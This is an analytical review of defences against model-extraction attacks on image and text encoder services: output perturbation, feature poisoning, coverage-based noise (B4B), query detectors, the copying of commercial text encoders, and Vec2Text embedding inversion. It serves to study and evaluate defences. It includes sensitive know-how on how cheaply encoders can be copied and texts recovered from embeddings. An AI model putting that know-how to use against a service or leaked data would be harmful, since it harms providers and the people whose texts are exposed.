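The provider can't see the attacker's network, so it computes $G$ from a stand-in. A stand-in with random, untrained weights worked best. To find $\tilde y$, the provider considers the answers that give one class a probability of 1, picks the one that would change the direction of the attacker's step the most, and moves the true scores part of the way towards it.

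In one variant, the perturbation must not change which class has the highest score. Suppose the true scores for a photograph are 0.60 for "stop", 0.30 for "no entry" and 0.10 for "give way". The service might return 0.52, 0.06 and 0.42. A customer who wants only the label still gets "stop", but the attacker trains his copy to score "give way" almost as high as "stop". As with label-only output, the provider can enforce this rule without knowing anything about the customer.

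The version without that rule gave the best results. On handwritten digits, it cut the accuracy of the strongest attacker's copy from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the service lost less than one percentage point. On a harder task with 200 species of bird, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the service lost two points. The direction had to be chosen carefully, because moving the scores towards a random class protected the model poorly. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) describes a later defence that changes the attacker's gradients more than this one does.

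Keeping the top label fixed protects users, but it also lets the attacker discard the altered scores and train on the labels alone. In Orekondy and colleagues' tests on CIFAR10, this recovered up to 100% of the attacker's original accuracy. Against such an attacker, the variant can protect a classifier no better than returning only labels does, and how much protection that gives depends on the task. With 50,000 queries, training on labels alone lowered the copy's accuracy by only 0.2 points on CIFAR10 but by 23.4 points on the bird dataset.

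The version that sometimes changes the top label gave more protection. The label-only attacker still lost nine points on CIFAR10, because some of his labels were now wrong. But customers get wrong labels too, so the extra protection makes the service less accurate for them.

### No label to hold fixed

An encoder provider would need a similar rule to tell it which changes leave the user's result alone. For a user with a linear downstream classifier, we can write one down. Let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be her weights for two classes, and let $m_{ab}$ be the lead that the winning class $a$ has over class $b$ on the clean embedding. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ to the embedding changes that lead by $(w_a - w_b)\cdot\delta$, so her answer stays the same if

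$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot\delta > -m_{ab}\quad\text{for every other class } b$$

If the provider knew her weights, it would have plenty of room to change the embedding without affecting her predictions. With ten classes, at most nine independent directions affect the leads, so an embedding of 512 values has at least 503 independent directions in which the provider could make such changes.

But the provider doesn't know the user's weights or leads, and a direction that is harmless to her may matter to another customer. The provider could keep $\delta$ too short to change anyone's answer, but a customer who distinguishes similar bird species may have very small leads, so $\delta$ might have to be very short. The user also trains her classifier on altered embeddings, so her weights depend on how the provider alters them.

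### Steering two gradients at once

Dziedzic and colleagues worked out what prediction poisoning would require for an encoder. In their analysis, the attacker and the honest user each have one gradient on the clean embedding and one on the altered embedding. The provider wants the attacker's two gradients to differ as much as possible and the user's two to stay as similar as possible.

For the attacker, they assume a squared-error loss. If $v$ is the clean embedding, $f_s(x)$ the copy's current output and $n$ the number of values in the embedding, his steps with clean and altered embeddings are

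$$a = \frac{2}{n}J^{\top}\bigl(v - f_s(x)\bigr) \qquad\qquad b = \frac{2}{n}J^{\top}\bigl(v + \delta - f_s(x)\bigr)$$

where $J$ describes how each of the copy's outputs responds to each of its weights. The perturbation shifts his step by $\frac{2}{n}J^{\top}\delta$. With zero-mean noise this shift averages out to nothing, which is why the provider has to choose $\delta$ deliberately.

For the user, Dziedzic and colleagues leave the classifier's gradient in general form. If her classifier is a single linear layer and we ignore its constant terms, her gradient is $(t-p)\,v^{\top}$, where $t$ is the correct label written as ones and zeros and $p$ is the list of probabilities her classifier predicts. Let $\tilde p$ be her predictions on the altered embedding. The cosine similarity between her two gradients is then

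$$\cos(t-p,\; t-\tilde p)\;\times\;\cos(v,\; v+\delta)$$

Her training is therefore safe as long as $\delta$ does not much change her predictions or the direction of the embedding. The attacker's step is easier to disturb because it depends on the gap between the embedding and his copy's current output, which shrinks as the copy improves.

This difference could favour the provider. Suppose the embedding has length 10 and the copy's output is 1 away from it. If the provider moves the embedding by 2, to the opposite side of the copy's output, the attacker's step reverses, but the embedding turns by at most 12 degrees, which many users might not notice.

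An attacker can collect all the embeddings before training starts, then train on them a hundred times. A perturbation that reverses a training step at one point won't do so later, when the copy's output has changed. It is then just a slightly wrong target, and training moves the copy towards it. A copy that learned the altered embeddings perfectly would serve the attacker as well as the service serves its customers. To protect the encoder, the perturbation has to be hard for a network to learn from the photograph and still do little harm to a downstream classifier.

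The calculation also needs information the provider doesn't have. To estimate the gradients, the provider needs stand-ins for the attacker's encoder and the user's classifier, and has to guess which loss functions they use. It also needs $t$, the label the user has given the photograph, which she never sends to the service.

Dziedzic and colleagues suggest that the provider could consider several possible tasks or make users choose one. With many users, the perturbation would have to satisfy many sets of labels at once, and each set restricts it further. Making users declare a task would give up much of an encoder's flexibility, and an attacker could declare a false one. The researchers describe the optimisation as complicated and computationally demanding. Their analysis gives reason to expect difficulty, but they don't confirm it with an experiment.

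### Feature poisoning

Liu and colleagues tested a simpler scheme, which they call feature poisoning. For each query, the provider looks for the perturbation that makes the attacker's own loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \lVert v + \delta - f'(x)\rVert + \lambda\,\lVert v + \delta - f'(A(x))\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon$$

Here $f'$ is the provider's stand-in for the attacker's copy, $A(x)$ is a distorted version of the photograph, and $\lambda$ is the same weight as in the attack. Only the limit $\epsilon$ protects the honest user, because her classifier doesn't appear in the formula.

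The researchers limited the perturbation in two ways. A length limit ($p=2$) restricts its overall length, so the provider can change a few values a lot or many values a little. A per-value limit ($p=\infty$) restricts the change to each value.

If we keep only the first term, the solutions are short. With a length limit, the provider moves the embedding directly away from the stand-in's output by $\epsilon$:

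$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{v - f'(x)}{\lVert v - f'(x)\rVert}$$

With a per-value limit, one term raises or lowers every value by $\epsilon$, away from the stand-in's output. The other term does the same for the stand-in's output on the distorted photograph.

This scheme gives the attacker a target that lies beyond the clean embedding and exaggerates whatever the stand-in failed to learn. Unlike the previous scheme, it does not reverse his gradient. If his copy gave the same output as the stand-in, his next step would point in the same direction as it would with the clean embedding. A second network trained in the same way will probably have trouble learning the same parts of the embedding, which may be why these targets are harder to copy.

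The tests used the same three small encoders and the same traffic-sign task as the rounding and top-k tests. With a length limit, the results were:

| Length limit | CIFAR10 encoder: user | CIFAR10 encoder: copy | Food101 encoder: user | Food101 encoder: copy | STL10 encoder: user | STL10 encoder: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.67% | 79.43% | 79.69% | 78.12% | 74.97% | 74.57% |
| 1 | 80.73% | 74.14% | 78.13% | 75.07% | 73.37% | 75.19% |
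| 3 | 82.43% | 71.12% | 74.11% | 72.79% | 73.59% | 73.70% |
| 5 | 80.44% | 72.85% | 73.49% | 71.70% | 67.51% | 71.19% |
| 7 | 75.81% | 68.38% | 63.32% | 61.50% | 60.84% | 60.83% |
| 10 | 66.91% | 57.56% | 48.14% | 51.68% | 48.28% | 53.41% |

With a per-value limit, they were:

| Per-value limit | CIFAR10 encoder: user | CIFAR10 encoder: copy | Food101 encoder: user | Food101 encoder: copy | STL10 encoder: user | STL10 encoder: copy |
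|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 79.29% | 77.96% | 76.87% | 75.52% | 71.01% | 74.67% |
| 0.03 | 74.18% | 71.25% | 69.59% | 69.93% | 64.60% | 65.59% |
| 0.05 | 70.75% | 56.52% | 64.43% | 58.24% | 60.26% | 56.73% |
| 0.07 | 65.61% | 50.13% | 58.04% | 50.24% | 55.45% | 48.30% |
| 0.1 | 56.92% | 40.27% | 49.49% | 42.07% | 49.60% | 42.65% |

The user's accuracy and the copy's accuracy both fall in 26 of the 30 combinations of encoder and length limit. Liu and colleagues conclude that feature poisoning degrades the copy by degrading the service itself. That is a fair summary for the STL10 and Food101 encoders. With a length limit of 7, for example, users and copies of both encoders lose between 13 and 17 points, and for each encoder the two losses differ by less than half a point.

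### Where the defence did better

The CIFAR10 encoder is an exception to that conclusion. With a length limit of 3, the copy's accuracy drops from 79.43% to 71.12%, while user accuracy rises from 80.67% to 82.43%. The attacker could have reached 71.40% without sending any queries, so on this task the perturbation removed the whole benefit of stealing without reducing user accuracy. None of the rounding or top-k settings on these encoders came close to that.

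The rise in user accuracy is probably chance, since accuracy often varies by a point or two between training runs in these experiments. The copy's accuracy fell by more than eight points, which is harder to attribute to chance, especially since limits of 1 and 5 also lowered it by at least five points while users' accuracy barely fell.

The other two encoders got no such benefit. At the same limit of 3, users of the Food101 encoder lost 5.6 points and the copy lost 5.3. For the STL10 encoder, users lost 1.4 points and the copy lost 0.9.

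The number of queries may explain part of the difference. The attacker sent 5,250 photographs to the STL10 encoder, 4,545 to the Food101 encoder and 2,500 to the CIFAR10 encoder. At a limit of 3, the copies' losses rise as the number of queries falls, from 0.9 to 5.3 to 8.3 points. The encoders also differ in their training data, so three cases are weak evidence. If this explanation is right, though, the attacker could get past the defence cheaply by sending more queries. Going from 2,500 to 5,250 would have cost another $8.80 at Clarifai's old price.

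The per-value results show that aiming the perturbation makes a difference. Rounding to one decimal moves each value by at most 0.05. On the CIFAR10 encoder, it left users with 72.87% and the copy with 77.05%. A crafted perturbation with the same limit left users with 70.75%, only slightly less, but the copy with 56.52%. Rounding errors tend to cancel over similar photographs, but the crafted changes probably don't, because the stand-in tends to make the same mistakes on such photographs.

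A per-value limit of 0.05 or more lowered the copy's score more than the user's on all three encoders. But a provider couldn't use these settings, because at 0.05 users of the CIFAR10 encoder score slightly below the 71.40% achievable without any queries, and users of the other two score well below it.

The length of a perturbation is a poor guide to the harm it does. Changing each of 512 values by 0.1 gives a length of $0.1 \times \sqrt{512} \approx 2.3$. Users of the CIFAR10 encoder scored 56.92% under that per-value limit but 82.43% under a length limit of 3, possibly because the length limit lets the provider concentrate on the values where the stand-in is most wrong, while the per-value limit leads it to move even tiny values by the full 0.1. The rounding results suggested that many of this encoder's values are not much larger than that. A provider therefore can't pick one safe length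 for every kind of perturbation. It has to measure user accuracy, which it can do only for tasks it knows about.

### What the provider had to know

Liu and colleagues deliberately gave the provider an advantage by letting it train its stand-in with the attacker's exact settings, including the distance measure, the distortions and the weight $\lambda$. The provider didn't have the attacker's photographs, so it used its own training images. A real provider would have to guess the settings too, and the researchers didn't test what happens when it guesses wrong. A wrong guess may not defeat the defence, since the classifier defence stayed effective when Orekondy and colleagues let the attacker choose other network designs and training methods. But that defence changes a handful of scores, and the result may not carry over to an encoder's hundreds of values.

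The attacker had a disadvantage as well, because he trained on the altered embeddings as if they were correct. If he knew the length limit, he could accept any output within $\epsilon$ of the returned vector $r$ and penalise only the excess:

$$\ell = \max\bigl(0,\; \lVert f_s(x) - r\rVert - \epsilon\bigr)^2$$

His copy would then not have to reproduce the exaggerated part of each embedding. This might not recover the clean embedding, since many vectors lie within that distance, and a large $\epsilon$ would leave him with little to learn from. He could also send more photographs or try a different loss. The good result on the CIFAR10 encoder was therefore obtained by giving the provider more knowledge than a real one would have, and a real attacker might try harder than the one tested.

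These experiments also don't rule out a better perturbation. The provider in them did not try to protect the user's gradient, which is half of what Dziedzic and colleagues say the defence requires. Protecting it might preserve more accuracy for a customer whose task and labels the provider knows. Customers whose tasks it doesn't know are harder to protect, and the traffic-sign results can't show how they would fare.

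### Half of a result

A provider that reads only about the attacker's losses could easily overrate these defences. *BESA* cites Liu and colleagues as showing that perturbation can reduce a copy's accuracy from 78.12% to 42.07%. The figures are correct, but they come from the Food101 encoder with a per-value limit of 0.1, the harshest limit tested.

At that same setting, user accuracy falls from 79.69% to 49.49%:

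| Food101 encoder | No defence | Per-value limit of 0.1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy accuracy | 78.12% | 42.07% | 36.05 points |
| User accuracy | 79.69% | 49.49% | 30.20 points |

The copy lost about six points more accuracy than the users did, but the service itself would misread half of all traffic signs. *BESA* omits the users' loss and presents the copy's drop in accuracy as evidence that perturbation works. It also states that real providers have adopted such defences because they perform well, but this result can't support that claim.

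An attacker may also be able to recover the copy's lost accuracy. *BESA* reports that attackers regained up to 24.63 points of accuracy against defences that used noise, rounding and top-k, though it did not test crafted perturbations like these.

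## Can a service perturb only suspicious accounts?

The perturbations described so far hurt honest users because they apply to every customer. A provider could instead monitor what each account sends and add noise only for accounts that look like an attacker's. Even noise heavy enough to make an embedding useless is acceptable if only attackers receive it, so this defense depends on whether the provider can tell attackers from honest users.

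Karchmer (2022) studied defences that try to detect theft from the statistics of a customer's queries, and set out two requirements. A defence is "complete" if honest customers can use the model freely, and "sound" if it stops adversaries. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a provider could get completeness by never adding noise or soundness by returning only noise.

Selective noise has come close to protecting classifiers from copying without reducing their accuracy. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes a service that gives wrong predictions only for inputs unlike its training data. Attackers tend to send such inputs because they don't have that data. The defense lowered the accuracy of the attacker's copy by up to 40%, while the service's accuracy fell by less than 0.5%.

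The provider of a traffic-sign classifier can reasonably suspect an account that sends photographs of shoes, but an encoder provider can't, because the customer may sell shoes. Defences for encoders are therefore based on how an account's queries relate to one another.

### Noise for near-duplicates

Some attackers send several distorted versions of each image, which honest users have less reason to do. Dziedzic and colleagues tested a defence that looks for this. The service records what it returns to each user and compares each new query with that record. If a query is too similar to an earlier one, the service returns random noise with a mean of 1,000 instead of the embedding.

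The attacker in the test used a contrastive loss and two versions of each image. The researchers measured similarity in two ways, by cosine similarity and by the distance between vectors:

| Standard deviation of the noise | User accuracy, cosine | Copy accuracy, cosine | User accuracy, distance | Copy accuracy, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.9% | 53.1% | 66.9% | 52.2% |
| 20 | 65.4% | 41.2% | 65.4% | 44.9% |
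| 40 | 65.3% | 44.7% | 65.3% | 45.7% |
| 60 | 66.0% | 41.8% | 64.7% | 45.4% |

In the first noisy row, the copy loses 11.9 points under the cosine measure and the user loses 1.5. When the same researchers added zero-mean noise for everyone, they found no such gap. Larger standard deviations don't help more, probably because a replaced vector already gives the attacker no information about the image.

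The detector behind these results makes many mistakes. A false positive is a query that the service wrongly treats as a repeat, and a false negative is a repeat that it misses:

| Measure and threshold | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Distance below 12 | 4.7% | 53.1% |
| Distance below 13 | 12.3% | 35.1% |
| Distance below 14 | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| Cosine similarity above 0.55 | 7.0% | 34.1% |
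| Cosine similarity above 0.50 | 15.5% | 21.3% |
| Cosine similarity above 0.45 | 31.4% | 9.4% |

Cosine similarity separates the two groups somewhat better, but no threshold keeps both error rates low. The comparison also uses the encoder's projection head, a small network that trainers usually discard, and the error rates were mostly higher without it.

These error rates don't fit easily with the small loss in user accuracy. If the service replaced 12.3% of a user's test embeddings with noise, she would classify about a tenth of those images correctly instead of two-thirds, and her overall accuracy would fall by about seven points. Users in the test lost at most 2.2 points. The researchers don't say which threshold they used in that test, so it may have been stricter.

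A bigger problem is that the defence catches only attackers who send several versions of one image. The attacker in this test got only 53.1% even without a defence. The squared-error attack in the same researchers' uniform-noise test needs only one version of each image, and it reached 66.3% before any noise was added. The attack on Clarifai also sent each image only once.

Some honest users send near-duplicates. A customer who analyses video sends frames that barely differ, and a shop may photograph each product from several angles. This defence would return noise for many of their images.

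### Noise that grows with coverage

*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence that doesn't depend on repeated images. It starts from the observation that a customer with one task, such as reading house numbers, gets embeddings from a small region of the embedding space, while an attacker trying to copy the whole encoder needs embeddings from much more of it.

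To measure how much of the embedding space an account has covered, the service divides the space into 4,096 regions, called buckets, so that similar embeddings usually land in the same one. It can do this by drawing 12 random planes through the space and recording which side of each plane an embedding falls on, which gives $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations. The service then tracks $E$, the share of buckets that each account's embeddings have occupied so far.

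The service adds zero-mean noise whose standard deviation depends on that share:

$$\sigma(E) = \lambda\left[\left(\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)^{E/\beta} - 1\right]$$

The provider chooses $\beta$, the coverage it considers too large, and $\alpha$, the approximate noise at that point. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the noise negligible at low coverage. With the main settings in the paper ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.8$, $\lambda = 10^{-6}$), the formula gives:

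| Buckets occupied | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.006 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.18 |
| 80% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 5.6 |

An attacker might try to stay below the penalty by spreading his queries over several accounts. B4B makes this harder by transforming the embeddings differently for each account. For example, the service can return $Ar + c$ instead of the embedding $r$, where the invertible matrix $A$ and the vector $c$ are secret and belong to one account. A user with a linear classifier can, in principle, lose nothing. If her weights for the original embedding would have been $w$, the weights $w' = (A^{\top})^{-1}w$ give

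$$w'\cdot(Ar + c) = w\cdot r + w'\cdot c$$

Her classifier can absorb the last term because it is a constant, and she finds suitable weights by training as usual. An attacker with two accounts, however, has two sets of vectors that don't match and has to learn a mapping between them.

Other transformations shuffle the values, pad the vector with constants or turn it into bits. The bits were the hardest to map between accounts, but they also reduced users' accuracy the most, from 75.47% to 68.42% on house numbers. Dubiński and colleagues used the matrix method in their main test and measured its effect on classifiers. Customers who compare vectors directly might fare worse, because the method can change which vectors are closest together.

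### Accuracy with and without B4B

Dubiński and colleagues tested B4B on a ResNet-50 encoder trained on ImageNet. Each honest user had one of four tasks. The attackers queried the encoder with images from ImageNet or from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned images from the web.

| | Small photographs (CIFAR10) | Photographs (STL10) | House numbers (SVHN) | Clothing (FashionMNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
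| User, no defence | 90.41% | 95.08% | 75.47% | 91.22% |
| User, B4B | 90.24% | 95.05% | 74.96% | 91.70% |
| Copy, 50,000 ImageNet queries, no defence | 65.20% | 64.90% | 63.10% | 88.50% |
| Copy, 50,000 ImageNet queries, B4B | 35.72% | 31.54% | 19.74% | 70.01% |
| Copy, 100,000 ImageNet queries, no defence | 68.10% | 63.10% | 61.50% | 89.00% |
| Copy, 100,000 ImageNet queries, B4B | 12.01% | 13.94% | 19.96% | 69.63% |
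| Copy, 100,000 LAION queries, no defence | 64.92% | 62.51% | 59.02% | 84.54% |
| Copy, 100,000 LAION queries, B4B | 40.96% | 40.69% | 34.43% | 72.92% |

This defense separates users from attackers better than any perturbation in the earlier sections. Users lose at most about half a point, while the copies made with 50,000 queries lose between 18 and 43 points. On the first two tasks, doubling the ImageNet queries makes the protected copy much worse, because the extra queries raise the account's coverage, which increases its noise.

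Opening a second account helped the attacker, but not enough to undo the defence. With two accounts of 50,000 queries each, the copy scored 39.56% on CIFAR10, compared with 12.01% from a single account with 100,000 queries and 68.10% with no defence. Splitting the same total over six accounts lowered the score to 26.62%, because the attacker used part of each account's queries to learn the mapping.

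Results were similar on a second encoder, a vision transformer trained with the DINO method. On CIFAR10, users' accuracy fell from 94.51% to 94.25%, while the accuracy of the copy made with 50,000 queries fell from 67.92% to 42.02%.

The protection comes from choosing who receives the noise. When Dubiński and colleagues gave everyone noise with a standard deviation of 10, users lost an average of 28 points over the four tasks and the copies lost 29. With B4B, users lost an average of about 0.1 points and the copies lost about 31.

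One figure in the paper is hard to reconcile with that comparison. The researchers chose their settings on the basis that accuracy falls to chance at a standard deviation of about 0.5, yet users in the uniform-noise test still scored 65.11% on CIFAR10 at a standard deviation of 10. The first figure may come from classifiers trained on clean embeddings and tested on noisy ones. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so it is unclear how much each noise level in the table harms users' accuracy.

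### Customers who need the whole space

B4B protects honest users only if they cover little of the embedding space. The three downstream datasets that Dubiński and colleagues plotted for the ImageNet encoder each occupied less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries, while ImageNet photographs occupied about 80% after 100,000. But the researchers chose narrow tasks to represent honest users. They argue that an encoder's training data must be much more diverse than any one customer's task. This is reasonable for a customer who sorts traffic signs, but not for every customer.

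A company building an image search engine for the web would send pictures of almost everything, much like those in LAION. Dubiński and colleagues found that LAION pictures, like ImageNet photographs, occupied a large fraction of the space. They welcomed this because it means that B4B also penalises attackers who use web pictures. But B4B measures only coverage, so an honest search company that sent the same pictures would get the same noise. If the company's coverage grew as fast as with ImageNet, the noise would reach a standard deviation of 1 after about 100,000 pictures, far fewer than a web index would need. Encoding that many would have cost only $320 at Clarifai's old price.

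Photo libraries and social networks that check uploads would have the same problem, and so could a customer with several narrow tasks. Suppose an agency runs its clients' projects through one account, and each project fills a random 25% of the buckets. Five projects then occupy $1 - 0.75^5 \approx 76\%$, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the projects fall in separate regions, as the researchers' plots suggest for different tasks, four fill the space.

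The penalty also gets worse as an account ages, because the count of occupied buckets only grows. A customer may train her classifier on the nearly clean embeddings from her first months and later have to use it on much noisier ones. Dubiński and colleagues didn't measure accuracy for any customer with a broad workload.

The provider can raise $\beta$ to tolerate customers with broader queries, but this also gives attackers more room. Lowering it restricts both. At $\beta = 0.3$, user accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 90.41% to 88.1%, although weaker noise raised it to 90.17%. The researchers warn that stricter settings could harm users whose tasks are more complicated than CIFAR10.

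Dubiński and colleagues also suggest that, instead of adding noise, the service could charge more as coverage grows or make the customer wait. This would treat an honest customer with broad queries better, since she would still receive clean embeddings, but it would deter an attacker less if he could afford the higher price.

### Can other detectors do better?

More recently, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) compared several ways of spotting attackers on services that run language models. PRADA, a detector designed for image queries, flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so it was no better than guessing. The paper also tested a coverage score from a 2026 defence that shares two authors with B4B. The score flagged only 1.9% of honest traffic but caught just 21.4% of attacks. That defence normally perturbs outputs instead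 of raising alarms, so this isn't a direct test of it.

Even with a low false-positive rate, most of the users penalised can be honest, because attackers are probably rare. If one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker and those last two rates apply to accounts, the service would penalise about 19 honest customers and have about a one-in-five chance of catching the attacker.

Liu, Guo and Dong's own detector did far better. It compares a batch of 1,500 queries with a store of past honest traffic and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. It flagged 0.3% of honest batches and every batch made up entirely of attack queries. It also flagged 59% of batches in which only 5% of the queries were attacks. Attackers who chose their queries to blend in were somewhat harder to detect at that 5% level, but their copies were about nine points less accurate.

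But the detector needs a record of normal traffic. In each test, the honest batches came from the same source as the stored traffic, such as film reviews or news articles. A general encoder service has no single normal workload, and a new customer's queries for an unusual task would also differ from past traffic. The tests don't show how often the detector would flag such a customer. The stored traffic must also be free of attack queries. When they made up 5% of it, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest batches.

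### Does selective noise refute the case against noise?

Selective noise narrows the case against noise but doesn't refute it. The argument that noise hurts users about as much as it hurts the attacker's copy depends on users and attackers receiving the same noise, and B4B gives them different noise. Its results are an exception for services whose customers each have a narrow task, at least against the attacks that Dubiński and colleagues tried.

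The extent of the exception is disputed. Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026) claim in *I Can Still Steal Your Encoder*, a paper listed by the University of Bath, that they bypassed all of B4B's protections and stole encoders that perform almost as well as the original. Even if B4B withstood that attack, a provider whose customers send a wide range of queries would have to either add noise to those customers' embeddings or let an attacker with similar queries collect clean ones.

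## Does the argument hold for text embeddings and search?

Text embeddings are often used for search. The customer embeds every document in a collection once and stores the vectors. When someone types a query, the customer embeds it too and ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. If all vectors have length 1, their cosine similarity is the inner product, written $q\cdot a$ below.

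Search tolerates less noise than classification does. A downstream classifier learns during training which embedding values to rely on, but a plain search system isn't trained, so it weights every value equally. Its results also depend on small differences among the best-matching documents. Each stored embedding keeps the noise added when the customer created it, so a document may rank too low for a whole group of similar queries.

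### Two documents that change places

Suppose a query $q$ and two documents $a$ and $b$ each have an embedding with 1,536 values and length 1. Document $a$ has a similarity of 0.80 to the query and $b$ has 0.78, so $a$ should rank higher. The two documents have a similarity of 0.70 to each other.

The service adds independent Gaussian noise to all three, about as long as the vectors themselves. Each noise value then has a variance of $1/1{,}536$. The gap between the two noisy similarities is

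$$(q+n_q)\cdot(a+n_a-b-n_b) = q\cdot(a-b) + q\cdot(n_a-n_b) + n_q\cdot(a-b) + n_q\cdot(n_a-n_b)$$

The first term is the true gap, 0.02. The other three average zero, so the expected gap is still 0.02, but each adds some variance:

- In $q\cdot(n_a-n_b)$, the query has length 1 and each value of $n_a-n_b$ has a variance of $2/1{,}536$, so the term's variance is also $2/1{,}536$.
- In $n_q\cdot(a-b)$, the squared length of $a-b$ is $1+1-2\times0.70=0.6$, which gives $0.6/1{,}536$.
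- The last term adds up 1,536 products, each with a variance of $\frac{1}{1{,}536}\times\frac{2}{1{,}536}$, which gives another $2/1{,}536$.

The three terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to $4.6/1{,}536\approx0.0030$, and the standard deviation is about 0.055. The order reverses when the noise pushes the gap below zero, which takes a shift of $0.02/0.055\approx0.37$ standard deviations. For a normal distribution this happens about 36% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

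For noise of length $L$, the same steps give a variance of $(2.6L^2+2L^4)/1{,}536$:

| Length of the noise | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that the order reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | below 0.0001% |
| 0.25 | 0.011 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.022 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.055 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 45% |

As in the stop-sign example, a customer could pay to send every text four times and average the results, which here would cut the reversals from 36% to 19%.

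Noise is much less likely to move documents on other subjects above the first document. Suppose a third document has a similarity of 0.40 to both the query and the first document. With noise of length 1, it almost never ranks above the first, so the customer's top results stay on topic but come in the wrong order. With noise of length 4, it ranks above the first about 25% of the time. If the collection has 10,000 such documents, an average of about 2,500 would rank above the one she wanted, and the search would be useless.

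The attacker runs his surrogate encoder without added noise, so he avoids these reversals. But search is a harder test for copies too, because a copy has to get small differences right, and its own errors can put documents in the wrong order.

### Copying commercial text encoders

Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, copied two commercial text encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. They collected embeddings for about 8.7 million search queries and web passages from MS MARCO, a public dataset, and trained BERT, a freely available language model, to return vectors pointing in the same directions. The embeddings cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere, and training the larger version of each copy cost about $198 in rented computing.

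They measured search quality with nDCG@10, which, like the score in Tateno's benchmark, reaches 100 when the first ten results are perfectly ranked. These are the averages for the larger copies:

| Collections searched | Cohere | Copy of Cohere | OpenAI | Copy of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sets of queries on MS MARCO | 71.1 | 71.8 | 71.7 | 68.8 |
| 17 other collections | 52.8 | 47.1 | 52.5 | 46.7 |

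On the kind of text the attacker had collected, the copies did about as well as the originals or slightly worse. On other collections, they scored nearly six points lower. Cohere's encoder was easier to copy, perhaps because it was itself built from BERT. Tamber and colleagues suspect this from its public tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces.

A stolen copy that loses six points may be worse at search than an encoder built without stealing. Tamber and colleagues mention an encoder that other researchers trained from the smaller version of BERT. It averaged 55.1 on a standard search benchmark, where the two commercial encoders scored 55.4 and 55.0.

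But a copy, unlike an independent encoder, is compatible with the original's vectors. When Cohere's encoder embedded the documents and its copy embedded only the queries, the copy averaged 51.9 on the 17 collections, less than a point below the original. A customer could pay once to embed her documents and then embed every query on her own computer for free.

Tamber and colleagues didn't test noise or rounding. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that perturbs a text encoder's output and then measures search quality for both honest users and a copy of the encoder. An earlier study of sentence encoders by Dziedzic and colleagues doesn't show how this would affect search. According to Tamber and colleagues, it measured simpler tasks and assumed that the attacker knew the original encoder's architecture and training data.

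We can still estimate how noise would affect the copy from the loss used to train it. Tamber and colleagues trained the copy to maximise the cosine similarity between its vector $s$ and the service's vector $t$, both scaled to length 1. The loss for one text is $-s\cdot t$, which averages to $-s\cdot\mathbb{E}[t]$ over the noise. Noise that favours no direction would therefore leave the best copy unchanged, as it does with squared error.

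The amount of text also helps the attacker. By the earlier rule for linear regression, a linear layer with 1,024 inputs and 8.7 million examples would pick up about 0.012% of the noise variance. If the noise were as long as the embedding, the resulting error would be only about 1% of that length. A whole network can memorise more noise than a linear layer, so its error would probably be larger, but the attack could tolerate a much larger error.

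An attacker who makes fewer queries gets a weaker copy. When Tamber and colleagues trained the smaller BERT on only 100,000 of OpenAI's embeddings, which would cost about a dollar, the copy scored 59.4 on the MS MARCO queries. It scored 64.9 with 400,000 embeddings and 68.6 with all 8.7 million. Noise would probably hurt the cheapest copy most, but an attacker could respond by spending a few more dollars on embeddings.

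This kind of training would also be hard to detect by its method, because developers use it legitimately. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) describes it as one stage in building small search encoders, with a larger encoder as the teacher. That stage requires only texts and the teacher's embeddings, not examples of which documents answer which queries.

### Recovering a text from its embedding

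Much of the research on noise and text embeddings concerns a different attack, called embedding inversion. The attacker has the embedding of someone else's text, for example from a leaked database, and wants to recover the text. He must be able to query the encoder but doesn't need a copy of it.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, developed an attack of this kind called Vec2Text. It works by repeated correction:

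1. A trained language model guesses a text from the stolen embedding.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the encoder and gets its embedding.
3. A second trained model compares the two embeddings and proposes a corrected text.
4. The attacker repeats the last two steps until the embeddings nearly match.

With clean embeddings, the attack exactly recovered 92% of texts that were 32 tokens (words or parts of words) long. It also recovered 89% of the full names in hospital notes where other researchers had inserted fake patient names.

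Morris and colleagues then added zero-mean Gaussian noise to embeddings from GTR-base, a text encoder that returns 768 values. They measured reconstruction with BLEU, which scores the overlap of words and short phrases from 0 to 100, and search with nDCG@10:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Approximate length of the noise | Search score | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.2 | 80.4 |
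| 0.001 | 0.03 | 30.2 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 29.6 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 28 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The search scores are low even without noise because the researchers cut every text to 32 tokens. The paper's main text says that a noise level of 0.1 preserved search quality, but the full results show that the level was 0.001.

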